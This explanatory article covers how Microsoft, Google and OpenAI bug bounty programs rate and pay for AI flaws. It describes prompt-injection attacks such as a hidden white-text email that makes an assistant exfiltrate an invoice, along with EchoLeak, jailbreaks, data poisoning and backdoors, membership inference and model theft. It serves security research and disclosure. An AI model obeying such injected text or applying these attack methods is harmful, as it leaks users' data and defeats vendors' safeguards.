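# How AI vendors' bug bounty programs rate the severity of AI flaws

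## How a reported AI flaw becomes a rating and a payment

A bug bounty program, also known as a vulnerability reward program or VRP, is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products. The company publishes rules on which products and flaws it accepts, how it judges their seriousness and what it pays. Such programs predate today's AI products, and Google has run its own continuously since November 2010. Google and Microsoft take reports through their own websites. Other companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts programs for many clients and may sort the incoming reports.

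Vendors were slow to agree on how to handle AI flaws, which were new to their bug bounty programs. OpenAI opened a bounty in April 2023 that excluded the behavior of its models (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Microsoft added an AI table to its existing severity scales that August, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), and Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI reports in October. Google launched a separate AI program in October 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty, for safety and abuse, in March 2026.

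Suppose an email assistant uses a language model to read a person's mailbox and answer questions about it. A stranger sends that person an ordinary-looking message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the newest invoice and send a copy to an outside address. When the owner of the mailbox asks for a summary of the week's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message along with the rest and sends out the invoice. Security researchers would call this a zero-click attack because the owner never clicked on anything.

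The security firm Aim Security found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* describes an attacker sending a harmless-looking email with a hidden prompt that directs Copilot to leak sensitive data. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and published an advisory in June 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gave its score as 9.3 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 scale for software flaws, and reported no sign that anyone had used it maliciously.

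### Four classes of flaw

The email assistant's flaw is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats some text as instructions. A language model receives its operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and any documents it is reading as one run of text, and it can misjudge which parts it should obey. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the text. For example, a visitor might get a shop's help chatbot to answer only in rhyme by telling it to ignore its instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside content such as an email or a web page, so a stranger can make the model act on the victim's data with the victim's permissions. Microsoft calls an indirect injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA.

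Some cases are hard to classify as direct or indirect prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) described links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. When a victim clicks one, the assistant treats the attacker's words as though the victim had typed them.

Model manipulation, or poisoning, is tampering with a model or its training data so that its later behavior changes. Suppose someone deliberately relabels some daffodil photographs as tulips in a public image collection. A flower-naming app trained on that collection may then label daffodils as tulips for every user. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), writing for Microsoft, described a commercial example in which a company trains a model on market data from a trusted website, and an attacker breaks into the website and plants false data. Deleting the stranger's email fixes the email assistant, but the flower app has to be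 retrained. "Memory poisoning", which Microsoft found in the pre-filled links, belongs with prompt injection despite its name, because it changes the notes an assistant keeps about its user, not the model itself.

Training data extraction means recovering records from a model's training data by querying the model. For example, if a cooking club trains a model on its private newsletters, a stranger might question the model until it recites a member's unpublished recipe word for word. Membership inference is a weaker attack, in which the stranger already has the recipe and learns only whether the model trained on it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the two separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The loss of the invoice in the email example is not training data extraction, because the assistant was reading the invoice at the time and had never trained on it,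 though the owner may not care about the difference.

The last class is the content-safety bypass, in which a product outputs content that its rules forbid. For example, a pupil asks a children's homework helper that has a rule against swearing for a scene with an angry pirate, and the pirate swears. A jailbreak, which is a prompting technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, is one way to cause such a bypass. Because this class is defined by the outcome and prompt injection by the method of attack, one report can belong to both. If the white text in the email only made the assistant's summary rude, it would be a prompt injection that ended in a content-safety bypass, and most vendors would rate it very differently from the theft of an invoice.

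### The path of one report

The researcher who suspects a flaw in the email assistant tests it on her own mailboxes, because Google, like other vendors, forbids testing on other people's accounts. She puts a fake invoice in one mailbox, sends that mailbox the message with the white text, and asks the assistant for a summary. If the invoice arrives in her second mailbox, she can submit a report.

A researcher's report affects how much she earns. As of June 2026, HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* calls for a specific title, numbered steps, a proof of concept and a realistic statement of what an attacker could do. Microsoft asks researchers to submit each flaw separately.

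The vendor then triages the report, making a first assessment of whether it is valid, in scope, new and severe. In July 2026 Microsoft estimated that this took up to two business days, and a month earlier HackerOne had estimated two to four. Google, which was receiving around 200 reports a week according to its *Frequently asked questions* of September 2025, allowed a few days. A large part of triage is checking scope, meaning whether the program accepts this product and this kind of flaw. An out-of-scope report normally earns nothing, however serious the flaw. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and leaks the victim's sensitive information, so the invoice would be in scope if the assistant were one of OpenAI's agent products. OpenAI's staff may also move a report between the safety bounty and the older security bounty.

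An engineer next tries to reproduce the flaw. Microsoft allows from a few days to two weeks for this and asks researchers to answer its questions within three business days. The engineer also checks whether the flaw was already known. Under its July 2026 rules, Microsoft still pays the first eligible outsider if it knew of the flaw internally but had not released a fix. Google closes a report if its own staff found the issue earlier and are already working on it. Both may pay something for a duplicate that adds useful information. Google also tends to pay once per root cause. As of December 2025, Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy* gives the example of a service that has switched off one protection on many pages, for which Google pays a single reward based on the worst page.

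The vendor then rates the flaw's severity, usually on four levels. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* of 2018 defines the company's levels by potential for damage, from critical through important and moderate to low. A bug bar is Microsoft's name for a published table that maps types of flaw to these levels. The rating affects both the payment and whether Microsoft's engineers receive the case for a fix. Microsoft sends them only important and critical cases. It closes low and moderate ones with the status "Complete", which in those cases does not mean that it has repaired anything.

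At Google, a panel of senior staff decides payment separately and is not bound by the priority label a report received at triage. The panel meets weekly, works out the most dangerous attack the flaw would allow, including attacks the researcher had not thought of, and votes. The payment then depends on the quality of the report. Under the rules of Google's general program in February 2025, a flaw that let an outsider read users' saved addresses on an ordinary Google site paid $13,337. A report that also explained the root cause and proposed a patch could earn one and a half times that, about $20,000, while a poor report could earn half, about $6,700. OpenAI pays larger sums with bonuses, up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings as of November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

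A vendor can pay a bounty before it fixes the flaw. Microsoft warns researchers that an award doesn't mean a fix is out, and says developing the fix is typically the longest stage. According to The Next Web, the finder of Reprompt, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

The last step is public disclosure. Microsoft requires researchers to keep a flaw confidential until it is fixed, and generally recommends waiting another 30 days so that customers can update. On HackerOne, each client chooses a disclosure setting. Under one setting, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if nobody answers the researcher's request to publish it. Under another, the report stays private until the client agrees, and a third prohibits publication. HackerOne requires researchers to ask permission to publish even those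 reports that the client has rejected, so a researcher whose finding was out of scope can end up with neither a payment nor the right to publish.

### Why scales for software flaws fit badly

Vendors had severity scales before they had AI products, and they developed them around defects in code. Microsoft still uses one for Windows. As of June 2026, its critical rows cover attackers who run their own code on a victim's machine, corrupt its memory or spread from computer to computer. A defect that allows such an attack is in a specific part of the program, the same input tends to trigger it again, and patching that part removes it.

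Many AI products pick each word partly at random, so an instruction hidden in an email as white text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI therefore asks that a hijack of an agent succeed at least 50% of the time. Triage staff can check a report against that threshold, but it is a poor measure of danger. A hidden instruction that works on 40% of attempts fails OpenAI's test, yet an attacker who sends ten such emails has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

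These flaws are also harder to repair, because engineers can train a model to ignore one wording of the hidden line and still leave it vulnerable to another. Bugcrowd, which ran OpenAI's bounty, gave this reason for excluding model safety issues in 2023, saying they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* of March 2025 make a related distinction between a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, and an abuse risk, which often belongs to a feature and needs protections around it. Reading mail from strangers, for example, is part of an email assistant's job. This also makes the root-cause rule hard to apply. If the root cause is that the model follows text it should only read, then every later prompt injection against that assistant is arguably a duplicate of the first.

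The old scales also measure the wrong harm in places. Marshall and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an attack which subtly alters a model's input can cause errors without giving anyone unauthorized access. For example, it can make a spam filter discard good mail. Ratings for data theft can also be inconsistent. The Windows table rates exposure of personal information as important at most, whereas Microsoft's AI table rates theft of a user's data without the user clicking anything as critical.

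The old scales still work for AI flaws with familiar outcomes. EchoLeak received a CVSS score because it let attackers steal data, which security staff already knew how to weigh. Disputes over such flaws are familiar too. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis called another Copilot flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that the victim had to click once. The scales break down mainly when a flaw's only outcome is text. Also in June 2026, the AI company Anthropic proposed a separate scale for jailbreaks, modeled on CVSS, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

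### Three kinds of published table

Vendors have responded to the misfit in different ways, which show most clearly in the kinds of tables they publish. Microsoft's table maps flaws to severity. A researcher looks up prompt injection, finds the row for its consequence and reads off a level, such as critical when the invoice is sent out without a click (ratings here are from November 2024). The table doesn't include awards, which Microsoft lists on the pages of its separate bounty programs, so the researcher needs both documents to estimate her payment.

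Google's AI bug bounty program lists its rewards in a table, with a row for each type of attack and a column for each tier of product. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that the highest reward in the table was $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product. A panel still weighs the impact of each report, but researchers can see the likely reward before writing one.

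OpenAI and Anthropic instead use a general severity scale for all kinds of flaws and add rules about which AI flaws can be rated on it. In July 2024 OpenAI based its initial rating of most findings on Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, a catalogue many companies use, and reserved the right to change the rating according to likelihood or impact. The 50% threshold is one of these scope rules. Another is in OpenAI's policy for assigning public identifiers to flaws, which in June 2026 excluded jailbreaks, false statements by the model and policy bypasses. In the email assistant example, the researcher could tell from these rules whether her report counts, but the people who read it would largely decide its severity and therefore its payment.

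## Microsoft's table: severity by consequence and by sensitivity of data

Microsoft's severity table for AI systems began with three categories. Inference manipulation covers attacks, such as prompt injection, that change a model's response without changing the model. Inferential information disclosure covers attacks that use a model's responses to infer hidden information, such as a record in its training data. Model manipulation, which Microsoft dropped in 2025, covered poisoning. Ratings are as of November 2024 unless otherwise dated.

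The table supplements Microsoft's older severity scales. It applies when an attacker works through the model itself or interferes with its training. Copying a model's weights from a misconfigured storage account is ordinary information disclosure, and editing the stored weights is tampering, so Microsoft rates both under its existing rules. The table is only a guideline. Triage staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit, and Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything the table leaves out.

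### Prompt injection and altered inputs

Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. An injection is critical if it lets the attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, with no interaction from the victim. If the victim has to click one or more times, the rating falls to important. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, the table gives the label "Content-related issue" instead of a severity level. Microsoft assesses those reports separately under its responsible AI principles and generally pays no bounty for them.

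The email assistant can produce all three results. The original attack, in which the assistant sends out the invoice, is critical because the owner clicked on nothing. The owner did ask for the summary, and Microsoft's table does not define "user interaction", but its example of no interaction is a zero-click attack, and asking for a summary is an ordinary use of an email assistant.

Suppose instead that the assistant cannot send mail by itself. The white text now contains instructions to end the summary with a link marked "View full invoice" and to hide the invoice details in the link's address. The details reach the stranger's website only if the owner follows the link, so the flaw is rated important. An attack that needs one click on a convincing link would get the same rating as one that needs three clicks through a series of warnings, although the first would work on far more people.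 However, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, as revised in April 2026, excludes flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions".

Microsoft had used the same reasoning for ordinary software. Under its sample bug bar, staff can lower the rating of a flaw in a server product from critical to important if the attack requires user interaction.

In the mildest case, the white text only changes the summary. If it makes the summary rude, few people would object to the flaw having no severity level. But the text could also make the assistant report that a regular supplier has changed its bank details, and the owner might then pay the next invoice into the stranger's account. The stranger has taken no data and the assistant has performed no privileged action, so on a literal reading of the table this flaw has no severity level either.

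Microsoft would probably have rated the false bank details as more severe under the first version of its table, from August 2023. That version gave an attack a higher severity if other users saw the manipulated response directly or if the response fed into decisions that affected them, and the false bank details meet both conditions. An attack whose result only the attacker saw was out of scope. By November 2024, Microsoft had replaced this test of who saw the output with a test of what the attacker gained.

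Under the newer test, triage staff don't have to rate every odd sentence that a stranger can slip into another person's summary. The test's weakness is that fraud often works through words alone, with the victim carrying out the harmful step. Microsoft knew that the table was narrow. On The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 7.17.24* (2024), Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said the company was focusing on security issues "at the moment" and planned to think more broadly.

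Microsoft also changed its name for the flaw. In 2023 it preferred "command injection", partly because getting text into a model's prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. If a stranger emails an assistant's owner a remark about the weather, the assistant reads it and carries on with its task. To be a vulnerability, the text has to make the model do something substantially different. Microsoft also wanted a name that covered commands hidden in images. By November 2024 it had adopted "prompt injection" and made "a specific security impact" part of the definition.

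Microsoft applies the same three outcomes to input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input so that the model misinterprets it. Researchers also call such inputs adversarial examples. For example, a door camera might recognize staff faces, and a visitor might wear patterned glasses that make the model mistake him for the manager. If the manager's office door opens, the visitor has arguably performed a privileged action as another user without the manager's involvement, so the flaw would be critical. In 2023 Microsoft required reports to show a clear change to a valid input that consistently led to incorrect outputs and had a demonstrable security impact.

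These outcomes fit prompt injection better than perturbation. A perturbed input makes a model misjudge something, which can do harm without any theft. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues listed the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because a certain color of light prevents its image recognition system from seeing the sign. The attack takes no data and uses no one else's permissions, so the later table, read literally, would leave it unrated, like the rude summary. A higher rating would depend on Microsoft's discretion.

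### Four classes of data

The severity of a disclosure attack depends on how sensitive the leaked information is. Microsoft sorts data into four classes, which it defines in its severity table for ordinary online services. Highly confidential data, such as payment data, customer data and software tokens, could do significant harm to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers if leaked. Confidential data, such as confidential source code and business account data, could do moderate harm. General data is business data that isn't meant for the public, such as a zip code with no link to an individual. Public data includes open source code and announced financial reports.

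The AI table combines the two most sensitive classes, with the following results:

| Attack | Highly confidential or confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data reconstruction | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Attribute inference | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Membership inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Model theft | Critical | Important | Low |
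| Extraction of another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| System prompt extraction | Not in scope | Not in scope | Not in scope |

The data classes can overlap. Microsoft's examples include real-time location data under general data and customer data under highly confidential data, so a customer's live location seems to fit both. If a model reproduced that location from its training data, the rating could be moderate or important. Microsoft also allows case-by-case exceptions. An outside researcher can't see how Microsoft has classified a model or its training data, so she may be unable to predict the rating even if she knows what she has extracted.

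### Attacks on training data

Training data reconstruction is Microsoft's term for training data extraction. The attacker has to produce a sufficiently accurate copy of a record, and the copy must be impossible to make without access to the model. In the cooking club example, a stranger who gets the model to recite a member's unpublished recipe meets this condition. If the club had also posted the recipe on its public website, the stranger would have shown very little, because anyone could have copied it from there. If the club were Microsoft's customer, the newsletters would count as customer data and the flaw would be rated important.

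In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to infer the rest. For example, an attacker who knows a member's name and the title of her recipe might use the model to infer its secret ingredient. Microsoft rates this the same as reconstruction, which seems reasonable because the missing part of a record may be the only sensitive part.

Property inference reveals something about the data as a whole, such as the share of the club's recipes that contain alcohol. Microsoft takes account of how sensitive the records are, but it rates both property inference and membership inference moderate at most. The lower rating makes sense for recipes, but it is harder to defend for a model trained only on the records of an addiction clinic's patients. An attacker who confirms that a neighbor's record was in that data learns that the neighbor was a patient there, whatever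 else the record contains.

The AI table also gives lower ratings than Microsoft's online services table for exposing the same data. Missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data are critical in the online services table, but a flaw that lets a model recite that data is important at most in the AI table. Microsoft's announcement of the AI table gives no reason for this. The lower rating might reflect how unreliable these attacks are, since an attacker who questions a model can rarely be sure of getting a particular person's record, though the difference would matter little to a customer whose record leaked.

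### How sure the attacker must be

Microsoft counts a disclosure attack only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", but it sets no threshold for either. The missing threshold matters most for membership inference, because the attacker ends up with a guess whose value depends partly on facts outside the attack.

In an example with invented numbers, a stranger has a collection of recipes and wants to know which of them the cooking club's model was trained on. Her attack flags 10% of the recipes that were in the training data (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not (its false positive rate).

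She tries the attack on 1,000 recipes, of which 500 were in the training data. It flags 50 of those 500 and 5 of the other 500, so 50 of its 55 flags are right, or about 91%. She then tries the same attack on the same model with another 1,000 recipes, of which only 10 were in the training data. It flags 1 of the 10 and about 10 of the other 990, so only one flag in eleven is right, or about 9%.

If *p* is the share of candidates that were in the training data, the chance that a flag is right is

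0.10*p* / (0.10*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

Each flag multiplies the odds of membership by ten, because the attack is ten times as likely to flag a member as a non-member. Even odds become 10 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 10 to 99, so a flagged candidate is still probably not a member. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the stranger would have to cut her false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01% for 91% of her flags to be correct.

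Microsoft's phrase also combines overall accuracy with the share of flags that are right, and these two measures can move in opposite directions. When half of the 1,000 recipes were members, 91% of the attack's flags were right, but it classified only 545 recipes correctly, including the 495 non-members it left unflagged. That is an overall accuracy of 54.5%, barely better than chance. When only ten recipes were members, accuracy rose to about 98%, because the attack left nearly everything unflagged and nearly everything was a non-member, but only 9% of its flags were right. Judging the attack by accuracy alone would rank the two cases the wrong way round.

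A researcher could therefore make a weak attack look strong by choosing a convenient mix of test records. A fair report would include both error rates and a realistic estimate of how many candidates are members, but Microsoft's table does not require them. The table is also vague about how accurate a reconstruction must be. If the model gets a recipe's secret ingredient right but the oven temperature wrong, triage staff have to decide whether the copy is accurate enough.

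### Models, other users' inputs and system prompts

Model theft is the only disclosure attack that Microsoft rates critical. Microsoft's example is an attacker who builds a functionally equivalent copy of a model using only its responses. As with training data, the rating depends on how the model is classified, so copying a model with public weights is a low-severity finding.

The attack is easiest to follow with a very small model. Suppose a bank's model multiplies an applicant's income and debt by two secret weights, adds a secret constant, and converts the total into a probability of repayment with a standard formula. The attacker can reverse the formula, so each query gives one linear equation in three unknowns, and three suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. Marshall and colleagues called this method equation solving. A large language model has billions of weights, which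 makes the method impractical, so an attacker would be more likely to train a second model on the first one's answers. Microsoft also does not specify how closely the second model must match the first to be functionally equivalent.

Copying a company's model can be critical, while extracting its customers' records is at most important. According to Marshall and colleagues, copying a model can put users at risk too. An attacker can develop attacks on the copy offline, then use them against the original. If the original filters spam or malware, the copy helps the attacker get past it. The copy can also be a starting point for working out what was in the training data.

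Microsoft rates the extraction of another user's input as important if the input is confidential or highly confidential, and low otherwise. In its example, an attacker sends the model a specially crafted input and the model reveals part of what another user typed. Because the attacker gets the victim's data without the victim clicking on anything, this also sounds like the critical case of prompt injection. A researcher might reasonably argue for either rating, and the size of the bounty depends on which one the triage staff accept.

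Microsoft has changed its position most clearly on system prompts. In August 2023 it rated attacks that extracted them by how sensitive the prompt was. In October 2023, when it opened its first AI bounty, for the Bing search engine's chatbot, it invited reports that revealed Bing's internal workings and prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program* (2023). By November 2024 the severity table listed such findings as out of scope for any class of data. The bounty rules then excluded only cases in which the model had "supposedly" leaked its prompt but might have made it up. The April 2026 rules exclude all attacks that aim to leak all or part of the prompt.

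The change probably saves triage staff a lot of work, because people often try to get a new chatbot to reveal its system prompt, and an invented prompt can look just like a real one. It also fits the test of what the attacker gains, since reading the prompt does not by itself harm another user. If an operator puts a password in a system prompt and the model reveals it, the operator cannot expect Microsoft to treat that as a vulnerability.

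### Poisoning, from the 2019 list to the 2025 removal

Microsoft's 2019 supplement to its bug bar, by Marshall and colleagues, starts with data poisoning and describes eight other AI threats, including model theft, membership inference and perturbed inputs. It explains the business risks but has no column for severity. It also has no entry for prompt injection. The closest is "neural net reprogramming", in which a specially crafted query makes a system perform a task its creator did not intend. Marshall and colleagues gave the example of outsiders using a poorly protected facial recognition service to build apps that produce deepfakes. They treated this as abuse, to be dealt with by closing accounts.

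The August 2023 table divided poisoning into two types. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, as in the flower app example. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's architecture, training code or hyperparameters, which are the settings that control training. For either type, the researcher had to show that the poisoning affected the finished model. A backdoor, meaning a hidden behavior that certain inputs trigger, had to still respond to its trigger after training.

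By November 2024, Microsoft had simplified its ratings for poisoning. A flaw was critical if the model made decisions that affected other users or produced content shown directly to them, and low if it affected only the attacker. Microsoft no longer used this older test of who sees the output to rate prompt injection, so the two sets of ratings could give strange results. Poisoning a flower app to mislabel daffodils as tulips for every user would be critical, while using prompt injection to put false bank details into an email summary would have no severity.

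On September 16, 2025, Microsoft removed model manipulation from the Copilot awards "to align with" the severity table, which implies that the table had already lost the category. The revision history contains no further explanation. One likely reason is that outsiders had little chance of proving such a flaw safely. To show that poisoned data affects a finished Copilot model, a researcher would have to get that data into the training of a product that other people use. Microsoft may still rate some poisoning attacks, because it can classify flaws that the table omits. Someone who broke into a storage account to change training data, for example, would also have exploited an ordinary security flaw.

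### What the ratings pay

Microsoft's awards for AI flaws have changed sharply since 2023. The following amounts are the maximum standard awards for each AI category, which in each period went to reports of high quality:

| Date of rules | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| November 2024 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| April 2026 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

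The 2023 amounts, which applied to Bing, come from MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*. On November 19, 2024, Microsoft doubled them for inference manipulation, model manipulation and inferential disclosure. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* reported that in early 2025 the company expanded the program from these three types of flaw to 14, adding familiar web flaws such as code injection. Model manipulation was then still among the best-paid types.

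Microsoft later cut the maximum award by about 73% for critical AI flaws and by two thirds for important ones. The revision history lists an update to the award table on May 16, 2025, without details, and the cut may date from then. In April 2026, Microsoft still offered up to $30,000 for a critical code injection flaw. It may exceed any of these sums at its discretion.

Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025), by contrast, introduced awards of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws in Copilot, which had previously earned nothing. By April 2026 the AI categories paid up to $1,000 for moderate flaws, and only code injection and one other type reached $5,000. The change still matters for membership and property inference, which can't be rated above moderate and so could not earn a standard award under the earlier rules.

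A report's category can affect the award as much as its severity does. In April 2026, critical ordinary information disclosure in Copilot paid up to $12,000 and critical improper access control up to $20,000, compared with $8,000 for inference manipulation. If a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest one. A researcher whose prompt injection leaks a victim's files therefore has good reason to explain exactly which protection failed, in case the flaw also fits a better-paid category.

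Several exclusions narrow the program. Microsoft pays nothing for a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker, such as one that makes a shop's chatbot answer in rhyme. It sends reports of flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, which could affect many of the disclosure attacks, because reciting training data is arguably a flaw in the model. It also excludes vulnerability types for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". A vendor working on a general defense against prompt injection could use that rule to turn down many individual reports, but it is unclear whether Microsoft has done so.

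The Copilot program covers only the consumer versions, which researchers must test with a personal account. From February 17 to March 18, 2026, Microsoft ran a separate program for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office version, open only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. It paid the same $8,000 for critical AI flaws and $4,000 for important ones, and nothing for moderate ones. Outside that event, payment for a finding like EchoLeak would depend on Microsoft's other programs or its standard award.

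### A wider scope and a stricter test of reports

In December 2025, Microsoft widened its bounty scope with a policy it calls "In Scope by Default" (Tom Gallagher, *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*, 2025). Critical flaws with a direct and demonstrable impact on Microsoft's online services became eligible for awards even if no existing program covered them, and new services would be in scope as soon as they were released. The policy also covers code that belongs to other companies or open source projects. If the email assistant used an open source library to read attachments, for example, a critical flaw in that library could now earn a Microsoft award.

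Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, as updated in November 2026, set a standard award of $5,000 for a critical flaw and $2,500 for an important one, unless a specialized cloud program pays more. A full report of the invoice theft would earn at least that, because information disclosure is an eligible impact. Moderate flaws and content-related issues don't qualify. Microsoft also won't pay for a third party's flaw if that company has its own bounty for it. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the wider scope had led to more than 300 additional reports and more than $800,000 in awards for flaws that would not have qualified before.

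On October 20, 2026, Microsoft changed how the quality of a report affects the award. The older rules had three levels, defined in Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*. A low-quality report contained enough information to reproduce the flaw. A medium-quality report added a reliable proof of concept with no unnecessary steps, and a high-quality report also added a detailed and correct analysis. In April 2026, low-, medium- and high-quality reports of a critical AI flaw in Copilot earned $2,000, $5,000 and $8,000.

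Microsoft (2026) now classes reports across its bounty programs as either Complete or Not Complete. A Complete report must include a reliable proof of concept, an analysis, the conditions for the attack and its impact. A report missing any required element is Not Complete. Microsoft judges completeness on the first submission and rates severity separately, so a badly documented flaw can still be critical.

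Under the standard policy, an incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount, or $500 for a critical flaw and $250 for an important one. If Microsoft scaled the Copilot awards the same way, a researcher who sent a working attack without an analysis would receive $800 for a critical flaw, compared with $5,000 under the older rules.

The new test may be harder to pass for AI flaws than for others. A researcher cannot see inside Copilot's model, so she may be able to say only that it followed text it should have ignored. Microsoft asks for the root cause "to the extent possible", which partly allows for this. It is less clear how reliably an attack must work. A hidden instruction may succeed on only some attempts, and the older definition accepted a proof of concept that reproduced the flaw "reliably within a reasonable period of time". A script that repeats the attack until it succeeds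 might meet that standard, but the October announcement does not set a success rate.

A researcher who thinks Microsoft got the severity, eligibility or bounty amount wrong can ask for one re-review by sending a written explanation, with any new information, within 30 days of the decision. Microsoft's second decision is final.

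## Google's table: prices by type of attack and by product

Google did not publish prices by type of AI attack until October 2025. For two years before that, it had a list of the AI flaws it would accept, and a panel priced them on a grid designed for abuse of Google products in general, such as mass fake reviews on Google Maps. The older list is more specific than the new table and covers several attacks that have no row of their own there.

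### The criteria of October 2023

Google published the list on October 26, 2023, as an extension of its existing bug bounty (Google, 2023). The list was still in the abuse program's rules in March 2025, and the summary below uses that version.

| Type of attack | Google accepted | Google rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose answers feed decisions affecting victims; extraction of a system prompt that contains sensitive information | Jailbreaks, false statements and offensive content in the user's own session |
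| Training data extraction | Word-for-word records containing sensitive, non-public information | Public or non-sensitive records |
| Model manipulation | Backdoors and poisoned training data, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | Other effects on output |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inputs that reliably fool a security control | Errors with no realistic path to harm |
| Model theft | The exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact copies, and models that are not confidential |

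The second kind of prompt attack would arguably have covered the false bank details in the email assistant's summary, because the owner uses the summary to decide where to send a payment, and that decision directly affects him. Microsoft's 2024 table has no severity level for the same attack.

For training data, Google distinguished only between sensitive and non-sensitive records, while Microsoft has four classes of data. A report that the cooking club's model had recited a member's home address would have qualified, but one about a recipe from the club's public website would not. A member's unpublished recipe is a harder case because it is private but hardly sensitive, and Google would probably have rejected the report.

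In its rules, Google also described training data extraction as "also called membership inference", which is a different attack. Someone who used membership inference to confirm that a neighbor's record was in the addiction clinic's training data would not have met Google's requirement of a word-for-word copy.

Poisoning was in scope only if it changed a user's account or data. Someone who poisoned the flower app so that it called daffodils tulips for every user would have earned nothing. If the same kind of tampering made an email assistant delete any message containing a certain word, the report would have been in scope.

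Perturbed inputs counted when they fooled a security control, such as a door camera that mistakes a visitor in patterned glasses for the manager. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign under colored light fits neither of Google's two rules clearly, because its camera is not a security control in the usual sense but the path to harm is obvious.

An attacker who solved three equations for the weights of the bank's loan model would have met Google's requirement for an exact copy. Training a second model on the loan model's answers would not have met it, however well the copy worked, but Microsoft uses that method as its example of model theft.

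For every type of attack, Google paid nothing for output that seemed to infringe copyright or for harmful uses of a product that were already possible with other tools. For example, a report of getting a chatbot to answer a dangerous question was out of scope if the answer was already online.

The panel priced the remaining flaws by impact and probability. Impact covered harm to users, such as privacy violations and financial loss, and the number of people at risk. Probability covered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim was to notice. A flaw rated high on both earned up to $13,337, and one rated high on one and medium on the other earned $3,133.70 to $5,000. Flaws rated medium on both, or high on one and low on the other, earned $1,337. A flaw rated medium on one and low on the other earned $100 to $500, and one rated low on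 both earned only public credit.

The invoice theft could have scored high on both impact and probability, since anyone who knows the owner's address can send the email and the owner can't see the white text. If the attack worked only when the stranger first guessed a long file number, its impact would be the same, but its probability would fall to low and the reward to $1,337.

Crouse (2023), in *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*, gave a much higher maximum of $31,337, which was probably the limit for ordinary security flaws. If so, a researcher's payment depended heavily on whether Google treated her AI report as a security flaw or as abuse.

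### What makes a flaw an AI flaw

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate AI bug bounty program on October 6, 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google staff as saying that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" under the older arrangement. Google moved AI issues out of the abuse program and gave them a definition and a price table.

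Infosecurity Magazine reported that, under that definition, an issue belongs in the AI program if interaction with a large language model or another generative AI system is an integral part of it. The invoice theft qualifies because it works only if the model reads the hidden line and follows it. But suppose the assistant keeps past conversations on a web page, and a user can open someone else's by changing a number in the address. That flaw would belong in Google's general program because the model plays no part in the attack, even though the flaw is in an AI product and exposes what people told it.

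The definition also seems to leave out AI systems that only sort or recognize things. A spam filter or a face recognition camera does not generate anything, so fooling one with a perturbed input might no longer count as an AI issue. This may be why the newer program has no category for perturbation.

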